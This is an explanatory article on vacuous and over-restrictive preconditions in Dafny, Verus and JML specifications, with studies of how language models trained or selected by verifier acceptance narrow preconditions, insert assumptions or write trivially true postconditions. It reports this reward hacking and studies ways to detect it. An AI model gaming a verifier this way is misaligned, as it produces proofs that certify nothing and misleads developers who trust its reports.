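# Over-restrictive and contradictory preconditions in machine-written program specifications

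## How a precondition or an assumption can make a proof easy

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a program meets its specification, a written description of what the program must do. The proof is usually done with the help of a tool called a verifier. Tests run a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification admits. Whoever writes the specification can make the proof easier by admitting fewer inputs, by stating a condition that no input meets, or by telling the verifier to assume that some fact is true. The verifier then accepts the program, correctly by the rules of logic, but the proved statement may no longer be the one that anyone wanted.

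Programmers have long made such mistakes. Language models now write specifications as well as code, and developers train some of them with a reward that depends on whether the verifier accepts their output. This training can teach a model to repeat shortcuts that get its output accepted.

Most of the evidence concerns Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in syntax for specifications. Its compiler can translate a verified program into C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Verus is a tool for Rust, a language for low-level systems code. Its users write specifications in a slightly extended Rust syntax, and Verus checks them before the program runs. Both Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver, an automatic logic engine such as Z3, for the logical reasoning. Lean is a proof assistant,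 best known from mathematics, that checks each step of an explicit proof built by a person or an AI system.

*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives Dafny and Lean versions of an olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor for every natural number n above zero. Both versions state the condition on n explicitly. In Dafny it is a precondition, `requires 0 < n`, and the solver proves the rest from an empty proof body. In Lean it is a hypothesis, `h₀ : 0 < n`, and the proof takes about twenty lines of explicit steps.

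### Contracts and the condition to prove

Programmers usually think of a specification as a contract between a piece of code and its caller. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must pay 100 francs and hand over a parcel that weighs at most five kilograms and measures at most two metres in any dimension. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes the client nothing if the parcel weighs six kilograms.

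A precondition is a condition on a method's inputs that the caller must meet for the method's guarantees to apply. Dafny and Verus mark it with the keyword `requires`. A postcondition, marked with `ensures`, states what must be true of the method's result if the precondition held when the method was called. A method with no `requires` clause accepts every input its types allow.

Write P for the precondition, S for the body of the method and Q for the postcondition. The verifier has to prove

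P ⟹ wp(S, Q)

where the arrow means "implies" and wp stands for "weakest precondition". The expression wp(S, Q) is itself a condition on inputs. It holds for exactly those inputs from which S finishes, without a run-time error, in a state that satisfies Q. So the formula reads: every input that the contract admits is an input on which the code works. Bakšys and colleagues describe how Dafny gets there. It translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which computes wp(S, Q); it then encodes the implication in first-order logic and asks Z3 whether the negation has a solution. A solution would be an input that satisfies P and on which S goes wrong. If Z3 establishes that none exists, Dafny accepts the method. In practice the formula breaks up into many smaller statements, called proof obligations: this array index is in range, that loop terminates, the postcondition holds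 on exit.

An implication is false in one case only, when its left side is true and its right side false. To refute P ⟹ wp(S, Q), then, one needs an input that meets P and breaks the code. Every condition added to P removes candidates for that role and supplies no new ones. In symbols, if P′ implies P, and P implies wp(S, Q), then P′ implies wp(S, Q) as well. Adding conditions in this way is precondition strengthening, and logically it can only help the proof. (An extra clause may still upset the solver's search, since solver heuristics react to small changes in syntax, but it cannot turn a true implication into a false one.)

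If P is made as restrictive as possible, it is false for every input, and the implication holds whatever S and Q are. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning that it succeeds because its assumptions contradict each other or because execution can never reach the point in question, regardless of the goal. *Design by Contract*, a set of course slides by Gotshalks, compares this to a job offer in which the employee's duties begin only under the condition "false". The slides say the employee should accept the job because they will never have to do any work.

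*Assumptions weaken properties* (2026), from the newsletter Computer Things, reaches the same result by starting from the property being promised. A system that has a property outright also has it under any added assumption, but the reverse does not follow, so each added assumption weakens the claim. For example, a parser verified only for ASCII text satisfies "if the input is ASCII and valid, the parser reads it correctly", but this does not guarantee that it will correctly read a name with an accent.

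### Four ways to get an average accepted

One example is a Rust function that takes two unsigned 8-bit integers (`u8`, whole numbers from 0 to 255) and returns their average, rounded down.

```
fn average(a: u8, b: u8) -> (m: u8)
    ensures
        m == (a + b) / 2,
{
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

The formula appears twice, with different meanings. In the `ensures` clause, Verus calculates with unbounded mathematical integers, so 200 + 100 is 300 and the average is 150. In the body, the sum has to fit into eight bits, and 300 is too large. Verus rejects the function with the message "possible arithmetic underflow/overflow". The rejection is correct, because an optimised Rust build by default wraps 300 round to 44, and the function returns 22.

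For this body, wp(S, Q) is a + b ≤ 255, because if the sum fits, the returned value is by definition the required one. P is "true" because there is no `requires` clause. The implication therefore fails for 200 and 100, and for many other pairs.

The honest repair changes the body and leaves the contract alone:

```
    a / 2 + b / 2 + (a % 2 + b % 2) / 2
```

Here `/` discards the remainder and `%` gives it. The two halves add up to at most 254, and the last term adds 1 exactly when both inputs are odd. No intermediate result exceeds 255, and the function now works on all 65,536 pairs.

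Narrowing leaves the faulty body as it was and adds a clause to the contract:

```
    requires
        a + b <= 255,
```

Verus accepts this too. For a given a, the clause excludes the a largest values of b, so it excludes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 255 = 32,640 pairs, or 49.8% of them. The precondition is over-restrictive because, although some inputs satisfy it, it excludes inputs that the method is meant to handle. A reviewer who reads quickly may well take the clause for good practice.

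A contradictory precondition excludes everything:

```
    requires
        a < b,
        b < a,
```

Each clause alone admits 32,640 pairs, but no pair satisfies both. Any body that compiles now meets the specification, including `(a + b) / 2` and `0`. Contradictions in real specifications are seldom this obvious. The single clause `a + b > 510` would also exclude every pair, since two bytes add up to at most 510, but it looks like an ordinary bound.

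A contradiction can also come from the contract of another method. Dafny's developers give the example of a search method, declared but not yet written, whose postcondition requires the returned index to be strictly between a start and an end. If a caller passes 0 and 1, no whole number lies between them, so Dafny has contradictory facts after the call and proves a false assertion about the result.

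The fourth version leaves the contract untouched and puts an assumption statement in the body, a line that tells the verifier to take a fact as true without proving it:

```
{
    assume(a + b <= 255);
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

The rule for an assumption statement is that wp(assume A; S, Q) equals A ⟹ wp(S, Q). The assumption becomes a condition on the right side of the formula, where it makes the proof easier in the same way as the `requires` clause on the left. With `assume(false)`, the right side is true for any code, and Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* uses that line to prove that 2 + 2 equals 5. Programmers also use assumptions legitimately while constructing a proof, to find out which missing fact would complete it, and remove them at the end. Trusted annotations, such as the `external_body` attribute in Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code*, make a verifier accept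 a whole function, lemma or axiom without checking it.

| Version | P | wp(S, Q) | Pairs the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | a + b ≤ 255 | none, Verus rejects it |
| Honest repair | true | true | 65,536 |
| Narrowing | a + b ≤ 255 | a + b ≤ 255 | 32,896 |
| Contradiction, original body | false | a + b ≤ 255 | 0 |
| Assumption in the body | true | a + b ≤ 255 ⟹ a + b ≤ 255, so true | 65,536 on paper, 32,896 in fact |

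### Who pays for a bad precondition

Verifiers check a program one function at a time. When Verus checks the body of a function, it assumes the function's precondition. When it checks a caller, it requires a proof that the arguments meet that precondition, then assumes the postcondition without examining the body again. This is called modular verification, and it keeps large proofs manageable. It also determines whether the burden of a bad contract falls on the caller or the function. According to Meyer, a stronger precondition requires more of the client (the caller) and leaves the supplier (the function) with less to do.

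Suppose some verified code calls `average(200, 100)`. With the narrowed contract, Verus reports "precondition not satisfied" and points to the clause. With the contradictory contract, every call fails this way unless the caller's own assumptions already contradict each other. Verus exposes the fault in both cases, but reports it as an error in the calling code, even though the call is reasonable.

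The assumption statement is worse because the contract still looks the same as the honest one, the call passes, and Verus proves that the result is 150. Verus also erases contracts and assumptions before compilation, so neither is checked at run time, and an optimised program continues with 22 instead.

A verifier checks a function's precondition only at its call sites. If nothing calls the function, neither an over-restrictive precondition nor a contradictory one produces an error. This is common with machine-written code, because each task in the standard programming benchmarks is to write one function. A model that also writes the caller can copy the `requires` clause into the caller's contract, and keep copying it up the call chain until it reaches a function called only from outside the program.

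Outside callers are usually unverified, and ordinary Rust code can call a verified function with any arguments of the right type, even ones that violate its preconditions. Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code* therefore recommends that functions open to such callers have no preconditions, and the command-line option `-V check-safe-api` tests whether a library is safe to call from unverified code. Where a condition is unavoidable, the guide advises wrapping the function in another one that checks the condition at run time. In its example of a list lookup, the inner function requires the index to be in range, while the outer one has no precondition, tests the index, and returns "none" if the test fails. A wrapper like that would make the narrowed average safe, but it would also reveal how restrictive the precondition is, since nearly half of all calls would return "none".

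### When a narrow precondition is right

Many preconditions exclude inputs for good reason. For example, a Dafny method in the teaching material of LEAP at Chapman divides a by b and requires b to be nonzero. Meyer mentions the stack, a store from which a program removes the most recently added item. A general-purpose stack has no sensible way to handle a removal request when it is empty, and only the caller has the context to decide what to do. Meyer calls contracts with strong preconditions "demanding" and those with weak ones "tolerant", and on the evidence of the Eiffel libraries he leans towards the demanding style.

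So the number of excluded inputs is weak evidence that a precondition is too strict. Gotshalks, following Meyer, offers a better test, which is whether the precondition can be justified from the specification alone, without reference to how the body works. The clause `a + b <= 255` is exactly right for a function that returns the *sum* of two bytes as a byte, because no body could fit a larger sum into the result. Verus's guide uses an equivalent clause, `x + y < 256`, to explain overflow, and its worked example of a function that multiplies a signed 8-bit number by eight ends with a precondition that limits the input to −16 to 15, precisely the range in which the product fits. On `average` the same clause fails the test, because the average of two bytes always fits in a byte and the restriction comes from a clumsy formula in the body.

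One way to mechanise this would be to have the verifier work out which inputs have a correct result, and flag any precondition that excludes one of them. This rule would catch the narrowed average and pass both division and the sum, but it would also flag binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range. Its precondition requires a sorted array, yet a correct answer exists for an unsorted array too, and a plain scan would find it. Programmers exclude unsorted arrays for speed, which appears in neither P nor Q.

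Whether a precondition is needed, harmless or evasive depends on what the method is for. Dafny's developers show a version of binary search that only has to keep the array indices in bounds. Dafny can prove this version without the precondition that the array is sorted, so the precondition is redundant. If a postcondition also requires the method to find the value, the algorithm needs the array to be sorted.

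A verifier cannot determine whether a precondition P records a real limit of the task or hides a fault in the code. It receives only P, the program S and the postcondition Q, and the formula it has to prove is the same in both cases. Dafny's introductory guide says that the tool proves code to match its annotations "assuming they are correct, of course!", and a proof of P ⟹ wp(S, Q) cannot establish that they are. Judging a precondition requires a separate statement of intent: a plain-language description, a set of test cases, or a reference specification that people have agreed to take as correct.

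Part of the question can be answered mechanically when there is a reference precondition to compare against. Meyer's rule for inheritance is an early example. When a class redefines an inherited method, it may weaken the old precondition but not strengthen it, because callers who rely on the old contract would have correct calls refused. Eiffel enforces this rule through its syntax, which joins the new precondition to the old one with "or", so the combined precondition accepts every call the old one did.

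Even a careful system can accept programs that do not do what was intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models write Dafny programs. It rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to a separate specification file, which rules out methods that guarantee nothing. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on MBPP-Rust, a set of Rust tasks, as did 14.82% on the LeetCode portion of VeriContest, another such set. These figures do not isolate bad preconditions, since a program whose postcondition is too weak can also pass the verifier and fail a test.

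### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is an attractive source of scores because it is automatic and, unlike a test suite, covers every input the precondition allows. The simplest scheme gives one point if the verifier accepts the attempt and zero if it rejects it. A finer scheme uses the verifier's error messages to give partial credit for each proof obligation that holds.

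Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, point out that a model can raise its verification score by changing what has to be proved. It can weaken the postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen the precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption. If the trainers fix the contract and check afterwards that it hasn't changed, the model can only insert an assumption. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model writes the contract itself and the reward depends on whether Dafny finds the generated clauses consistent with given code, so the model also chooses the precondition P.

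If the model can edit the contract, the one-point scheme gives all four accepted versions of `average` the same point. The real fix is the hardest to find because it needs a new formula, while each of the others needs only a line or two. Ma and colleagues observe that when an untrained model must produce both code and proof, nearly every attempt fails, and that the model learns nothing from a batch of failures. If one attempt in an otherwise failing batch passes because of an extra `requires` clause, the update has only that clause to reinforce.

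## Java and C programs: how often verified specifications exclude valid inputs

Counting over-restrictive preconditions requires a list of inputs that each method should handle and a way to check whether its precondition admits them. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) provides both for Java. It uses a tool called Spec-Harness to score 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. The specifications are in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which puts contracts in comments above the code and uses the same `requires` and `ensures` keywords as Dafny and Verus. The verifier, OpenJML, also relies on an SMT solver.

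Six language models, from the open-weight CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of the specifications. Two older tools that use no learned model produced the rest: Houdini, which fills in templates, and Daikon, which runs the program and generalises from the values it records. The methods come from two benchmarks, SpecGenBench (120 methods) and FormalBench (662 methods). Misu and colleagues renamed every class `Solution` and every method `solve`, so that a name like `BinarySearch` could not reveal the purpose.

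These tasks start with working code that lacks only a contract, so faults are easier to attribute than they were for `average`. If a precondition excludes an input on which the code returns the right answer, the fault is in the precondition.

### Testing a precondition on one input at a time

For each method, Spec-Harness needs some valid inputs with their correct outputs. Where they exist, it also uses invalid inputs, such as a null reference or a number outside the method's range. It computes two scores for the precondition:

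valid-input acceptance = valid inputs admitted / valid inputs decided

invalid-input rejection = invalid inputs excluded / invalid inputs decided

Neither score is very informative alone, because a method with no `requires` clause gets 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and a contradictory precondition gets the reverse. Two further scores measure the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts and the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects.

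A JML clause can range over every element of an array or every integer, so Java cannot simply run it to see whether an input passes. Spec-Harness asks the verifier instead. It replaces the body of the method with a stub, a few lines that set the parameter to one concrete value, and OpenJML has to prove the clause at that point. In the usual notation the obligation is

{true} x := i {ψ(x)}

which reads: from any starting state, once x has the value i, the precondition ψ holds. The method's own code plays no part.

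When x has a fixed value, the clause is either true or false, but the solver may fail to determine which. Misu and colleagues allow it 300 seconds per proof obligation. They count a verdict only if OpenJML proves the clause or its negation. Without this rule, a solver timeout would be mistaken for a strict precondition.

An older measure has that problem. FormalBench computes its "completeness rate" by altering the code and counting how often verification then fails. Misu and colleagues examined the failures on 55 specifications and found that only 27% came from a postcondition that rejected the altered behaviour. Timeouts made up 32%, and other verification failures made up 40%.

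To check the scores, two raters judged 100 specifications by hand. On the 55 that both measures could handle, their completeness ratings correlated better with FormalBench's rate (0.72) than with the share of altered outputs rejected (0.45). So FormalBench's older measure ranks specifications better, but it doesn't identify which clause is wrong. The check also showed that the harness causes some low scores. For example, OpenJML's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding, and a stub cannot express a method that changes an array in place.

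The sample for each method is also small, since Spec-Harness scored each specification on only five valid input-output pairs. Misu and colleagues mostly report how many specifications reach a score of 0.75, which means four out of five pairs if the solver decides every check. This is a crude measure of a single method, but it is adequate for comparing thousands of them.

### A case converter that refuses digits

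`changeCase`, from SpecGenBench, takes one character. It turns lower-case letters into upper case and upper-case letters into lower case, and returns anything else unchanged. One model gave it this precondition:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
```

This range covers character codes 65 to 122, which are the 52 unaccented letters and the six symbols between `Z` and `a`. It excludes 37 of the 95 printable ASCII characters, namely the space, all the digits and most punctuation. It allows only 58 of the 65,536 values a Java `char` can take. The code has one branch for characters below `A` and another for characters above `z`, both of which return the character unchanged, but neither branch can run under this precondition.

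For the character `!`, the stub amounts to two lines:

```
char c = '!';
//@ assert c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
```

OpenJML can prove the negation, so `!` counts as excluded. If the five test inputs were `q`, `M`, `_`, `7` and `!`, the precondition would accept three of them, and its valid-input acceptance would be 0.6.

Verification did not depend on this clause, because the postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter produce some upper-case letter, and the code does that with or without a precondition. The clause may have come from treating the `'A'` and `'z'` in the code as the limits of the input. Whatever its source, it is a mistake about what the method is for, but Spec-Harness scores it the same as a precondition added to get the code past the verifier.

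The postcondition also has a problem that the precondition scores cannot detect. It begins "if c is a lower-case letter", so it doesn't constrain the result for any other character, and even for `q` it would allow the result `A`. A postcondition of the form "if A, then Q" guarantees no more than a plain Q under the precondition A, although it also allows calls with inputs outside A. Daikon's output is an extreme case. For a method that computes absolute values, a typical Daikon postcondition states that if the input is one of three values seen during testing, the result is one of three values seen during testing. Such a contract can have perfect valid-input acceptance even though it constrains the result for only three inputs. Only the test with altered outputs reveals this problem.

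### Houdini and the contradictions that nobody refuted

Houdini had the highest verification rate, at 94% on SpecGenBench and 67% on FormalBench. But 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition also had a precondition that rejected every valid input, so they were verified only vacuously.

Flanagan and Leino introduced the method in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (2000) to spare programmers the work of annotating old code. Houdini generates many candidate clauses from templates, adds them all to the program and runs the verifier. It deletes every clause that the verifier refutes and runs the verifier again, repeating this until the verifier refutes no more clauses. The remaining clauses are the largest set of candidates that the verifier does not refute.

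The candidates routinely contradict each other. For example, the templates yield both `f < 0` and `f >= 0` for an integer field `f`. Flanagan and Leino saw no harm in this, because a newly constructed object cannot satisfy both, so the verifier refutes at least one. The verifier checks candidate preconditions against the program's calls, so it removes `x >= 0` if some call might pass a negative number.

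They even use this to find dead code, by adding `requires false` to the candidates for every routine. Any call refutes that clause, so if it survives, nothing calls the routine. In Cobalt, a 36,000-line program, 17% of 780 such clauses survived.

Houdini's developers restricted the candidates by hand where there was no code to refute them. The `main` method, where a Java program starts, has no caller inside the program, so Houdini generates just one precondition for it, which Java's run-time system guarantees. For library methods whose code was unavailable, the developers allowed only postconditions that were consistent with each other. Otherwise the verifier would treat a call to the library as never returning and would not check the code after it.

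No code calls the methods in the Java benchmarks, so the verifier never refutes a candidate precondition and Houdini never deletes one. Contradictory preconditions therefore accumulate. Once a method's precondition is contradictory, the verifier cannot refute its postconditions either.

The scores fit this explanation. Only 8% of the SpecGenBench tasks and 5% of the FormalBench tasks reached a valid-input acceptance of 0.75. On invalid-input rejection, 49% and 43% reached that level, since a precondition that rejects everything also rejects the invalid inputs. Five rejected inputs do not prove that a precondition is contradictory, because it might just be very narrow, but contradiction is far more likely given how Houdini assembles its preconditions. A reachability check, which tests whether any execution can satisfy the assumptions and arrive at a given point, would catch these contradictions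 but would pass `changeCase`.

The exact rates probably depend on the set-up. *SpecGen* (2024), which introduced SpecGenBench, also ran Houdini on it and got verifiable specifications for only 42 of the 120 methods. *SpecGen* treated every specification that passed the verifier as correct, so its results cannot show how many of the 42 were vacuous.

Houdini keeps any clause that the verifier does not refute. In a program without callers, that rule alone produces contradictory preconditions nine times out of ten. Training a model on verifier acceptance applies a similar rule to whatever the model writes. A model writes fewer and more plausible clauses than Houdini, so it may not produce contradictions as often, but the verifier does no more to discourage bad preconditions. In ordinary software, people discourage them. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) note that programmers object when a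 tool infers preconditions that are too strong, because these cause false warnings wherever the method is called.

### Specifications from language models

Houdini produced fewer than 4% of the specifications in the study, so the pooled results mostly describe language models. Misu and colleagues dropped two specifications and scored the other 14,934. Of these, 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. Another 25.7% scored zero on every measure, because they had no postcondition or because the model had changed the code. In one configuration, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B returned 255 FormalBench methods without any annotations, and all of them counted as verified.

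In *Path2Spec*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared generated contracts with human-written ones for the same 125 Java programs. They generated the contracts with GPT-3.5-turbo and the *SpecGen* method, which feeds the verifier's error messages back to the model and then tries variants of the clauses that still fail. The method produced verified counterparts for 107 of the 173 human-written precondition-postcondition pairs. An SMT solver then checked whether each generated precondition allowed every input that the human-written one allowed, and whether each generated postcondition guaranteed at least as much as the human-written one.

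In 37 of the 107 pairs (34.6%), the generated contract was weaker overall: it covered fewer inputs, allowed more outputs, or both. In another 29 (27.1%), it was weaker in some respects and stronger in others, for example because its precondition and postcondition were both stronger than the human ones. An over-restrictive precondition can fall into either group, so at most 66 of the 107 generated contracts had one, and probably far fewer did. When Huang and colleagues read the contracts, the main fault they found was oversimplification, as in a postcondition requiring an integer result to lie between the smallest and largest possible integers.

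*SpecGen*'s search method helps to explain this. When the verifier refutes a clause, the search replaces it with a variant, and if all the variants fail, it ends with an empty specification, which verifies trivially. Huang and colleagues reran the method and found that between 25% and 33% of the verified specifications from GPT-3.5-turbo had no postcondition or one that was always true. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the figure was between 13% and 19%. Selection by the verifier therefore weakens or removes postconditions, because the code can violate them, but leaves preconditions unchanged, because nothing can violate them in a program without callers.

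### Coding agents, with and without the scores

Misu and colleagues also tested coding agents, which can run the verifier themselves and revise their work. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and their own agent VeriAct, also with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent worked on the 120 methods of SpecGenBench and on 120 from FormalBench, with ten tool calls per method. It did this once with only the verifier and once with the four Spec-Harness scores as well. The scores the agents saw came from different test inputs than those in the final evaluation.

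| Agent and benchmark | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores | Acceptance ≥ 0.75, without scores | Acceptance ≥ 0.75, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% | 88% | 72% | 82% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% | 45% | 49% | 38% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% | 69% | 50% | 60% |
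| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% | 68% | 52% | 57% |

All the percentages are shares of the 120 tasks. An attempt counts against acceptance if it fails to verify, or if it verifies but has no postcondition, however good its precondition. The first acceptance figure therefore does not mean that 32% of Claude Code's preconditions are too strict.

The other scores allow a better estimate. Without feedback, 86% of Claude Code's SpecGenBench specifications verified and 68% reached the threshold for accepting valid inputs, so at most 18% of the tasks ended with a verified specification whose precondition was too strict. In 81% of the tasks, the specification accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, which is possible only if it verified and had a postcondition. Since only 68% reached the threshold for valid inputs, at least 13% of the tasks had a verified specification with a postcondition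 and a precondition that was too strict. The same calculation gives a range of 4% to 6% with feedback, and 15% to 35% for VeriAct on FormalBench without feedback.

Feedback therefore seems to help, even where the acceptance figure in the table fell. Claude Code's figure on FormalBench dropped from 49% to 38%, but its verification rate fell further. Among its verified specifications, acceptance rose from 72% to 84%, and the same ratio rose for every agent on both benchmarks. Part of that rise may come from agents no longer omitting the postcondition. The agents were told to reach 0.75 on the postcondition scores only, so any improvement in their preconditions was a by-product. Each agent ran once per task, so small differences mean little. Rewards built on tests use the same kind of information as this feedback, but during training.

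The two raters examined 350 of the methods and found that 70% need no explicit precondition. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and an automatic measure matched their judgement in 99% of cases. Some of these methods do fail on certain inputs, but JML rules out null references by default, which probably covers many such cases. An agent that never wrote a `requires` clause would thus have been right about the precondition for most of the methods, and the strict preconditions that the agents did write were mostly unnecessary.

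### Why a study of C programs found so little

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) conclude, more reassuringly, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that language models rarely write logically inconsistent specifications. VeriFast is a verifier for C, Java and Rust that keeps track of which parts of memory a function may touch. It needs many hints to do this, and the study tested whether models could supply them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each worked on 303 C functions in three forms, with a plain English description, a formal contract, or a fuller formal contract that also stated technical conditions such as limits on integers. Of the 2,727 results, 855 (31.4%) verified.

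The researchers then repaired 354 of the failed results by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they found. Of these, 383 were syntax or type errors. Another 1,167 were "practical", meaning the specification was logically sound but VeriFast lacked a hint. Only 102, or 6%, were "theoretical", which the study describes as logically inconsistent.

The study defines a theoretical error as a verification failure that occurs because a specification is "logically incorrect or insufficient". Such a specification need not contradict itself. In the study's example, a statement about a loop specifies that an array has ten elements, but the proof needs to know that it has ten zeros. Only 22 of the 102 theoretical errors were in contracts or in the definitions that contracts use.

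The choice of sample matters even more, because all 1,652 errors come from functions that VeriFast rejected. A contradictory precondition makes a function verify, so a function with one would never have entered this sample. The 6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 855 verified functions have vacuous proofs.

Another part of the study does cover the verified functions. At least two researchers compared the contract in each of the 2,727 results with the one the model had received. They judged 2,375 to be equivalent, 146 stronger, 116 weaker and 90 changed in some other way. Fan and colleagues count both the equivalent and the stronger contracts as preserving the intended behaviour, which gives 92%. This is reasonable for postconditions, since a stronger one promises more, but a stronger precondition covers fewer inputs.

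They had a reason to be lenient, because some C functions cannot be verified without a stronger contract. *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast* (Rego et al., 2024), a smaller study that the later one builds on, gives the example of a function that adds one to a counter, which needs the precondition that the counter is below the largest possible integer. A model that receives the contract without this condition has to add it, and the condition is justified, like the limit on the sum of two bytes. Needless strengthening of preconditions also appears to have been rare in the smaller study. GPT-4o strengthened the contract in 7 of 126 files, and in 6 of those the extra condition was in the postcondition. It also sometimes removed a necessary limit from a precondition.

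Even allowing for the gaps in the C figures, there are reasons to expect fewer bad preconditions in the C experiments than in the Java ones. For two thirds of the C results, the model started from a formal contract that it could leave unchanged, and it strengthened the contract in 43 of 1,818 cases (2.4%). With only an English description, it did so in 103 of 909 cases (11.3%), though the English cases were hard to judge and the researchers' agreement on contracts was only fair (kappa of 0.38). The models in the Java study had only code with the names removed, without a contract or description.

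The models in the C study also had only one attempt at each function and never saw the verifier's response, so no step favored specifications that the verifier would accept. *SpecGen* and the Java agents revised their specifications in response to the verifier, and Houdini works entirely by selecting specifications the verifier accepts. The worst preconditions appeared where this selection was strongest, but the languages, verifiers and tasks differ too much to attribute the result to selection alone. A fairer comparison would score the 855 verified C functions on valid inputs, as Spec-Harness does for Java. Misu and colleagues plan to adapt Spec-Harness to Frama-C, another verifier for C, and to Verus.

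## Re:Form and SpecRL: two rewards for Dafny specifications

In the Java experiments, a verifier selected among finished specifications. Re:Form and SpecRL use the Dafny verifier during training instead, so its results change the model that writes the specifications. In both systems, the model receives working Dafny code without annotations and must return the same code with preconditions, postconditions and anything else the proof needs, mainly loop invariants. A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start of each iteration.

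A reward for verification alone was not enough, and the two systems supplement it differently. *Re:Form* compares the generated contract with a reference specification. SpecRL counts how many wrong outputs the contract rules out (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis*).

### Training on Dafny's verdict alone

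Little Dafny code is publicly available. Re:Form found about 1,200 usable programs and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce the rest of its roughly 20,000, by translating Python programs and writing contracts for them. When Dafny rejected a program, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times. Re:Form kept the programs that passed and used their machine-written contracts as the reference specifications. It then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to imitate 3,000 of the programs, used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning and held back 512 for evaluation.

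The simplest version of the training gives a syntax reward if the annotated program compiles and a verification reward if Dafny then verifies it. The models learned to get programs verified, but according to *Re:Form*, they did so partly by leaving out clauses that Dafny might fail to prove and by writing statements that are true of any program, such as `ensures 0 <= 30` and `ensures "abc" == "abc"`.

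These examples all concern postconditions. The preconditions could even get wider, as they did for a program that searches for the letter p in a square grid with n rows. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a p and guarantees that the method returns the position of one. The model trained on the verification reward dropped that requirement and guaranteed only that both coordinates lie between −1 and n − 1. With such a weak postcondition, a method needs a precondition only to prevent run-time errors, so the model would gain little by also excluding hard inputs. *SpecGen*'s search for Java contracts failed in a similar way.

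### The subset reward

Re:Form's developers responded with a third reward, the subset reward, for contracts at least as strong as the reference. Write R for the reference and G for the generated contract. Dafny has to prove two implications:

R_pre ⟹ G_pre

R_pre ⟹ (G_post ⟹ R_post)

The first condition means that the generated precondition accepts every input that the reference precondition accepts. This is Meyer's inheritance rule, with the model replacing the programmer who redefines a method. The second condition means that, for those inputs, the reference postcondition allows every result that the generated postcondition allows.

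A small method called `Divide100`, which returns 100 / x, shows the upper implication at work. One of the trained models gave it this contract:

```
requires x != 0
requires x != 0 && 100 % x == 0
ensures y == 100 / x
```

Dafny verified the program, and *Re:Form* presents it as a success, because the model made a hidden assumption about the divisor explicit. The clause `x != 0` does that. But the next line also demands that x divide 100 without remainder, which only 18 integers do. It excludes 3, for example, although the code returns 33 for 3 and the postcondition holds there. Against a reference that required only `x != 0`, the upper implication would be

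x ≠ 0 ⟹ (x ≠ 0 and 100 mod x = 0)

and the input 3 refutes it. The example came from a demonstration on six small programs, for which the developers reported whether Dafny verified the result and made no comparison with a reference.

A contradictory precondition turns the upper implication into R_pre ⟹ false, which fails if the reference admits even one input. The lower implication does not rule out such a precondition, since G_pre does not occur in it. A model could satisfy the lower implication by pairing `requires false` with a perfect postcondition.

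The opposite way to game the reward is to make the postcondition too strong. A contract with no precondition and the postcondition `ensures false` passes both implications, because a false statement implies anything. Only verification against the code rejects it, since no method that returns a result can satisfy `false`. The subset reward therefore relies on the verifier to limit how strong the postcondition can be, and on the reference to limit how few inputs the contract can cover.

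On the 512 held-out programs, the subset reward led to fewer verified programs but many stronger contracts. The table gives the results for the four larger models, with one attempt per program.

| Model size | Verified: before RL | Verified: verification reward | Verified: subset reward added | At least as strong: before RL | At least as strong: verification reward | At least as strong: subset reward added |
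|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.6% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 22.1% | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| 3B | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

Training the 1.5B model on the verification reward raised the share of programs that verified by 44 percentage points, but raised the share of contracts as strong as the reference by only 5 points. If every contract in the last three columns also verified, the share of the model's verified contracts that matched the reference was 53% before reinforcement learning, 31% after training on the verification reward, and 56% with the subset reward.

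Re:Form also introduces a harder test, DafnyComp, built from programs that chain several LeetCode functions. After training with the subset reward, the 14B model verified 14.0% of 300 of these programs, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The share of contracts at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

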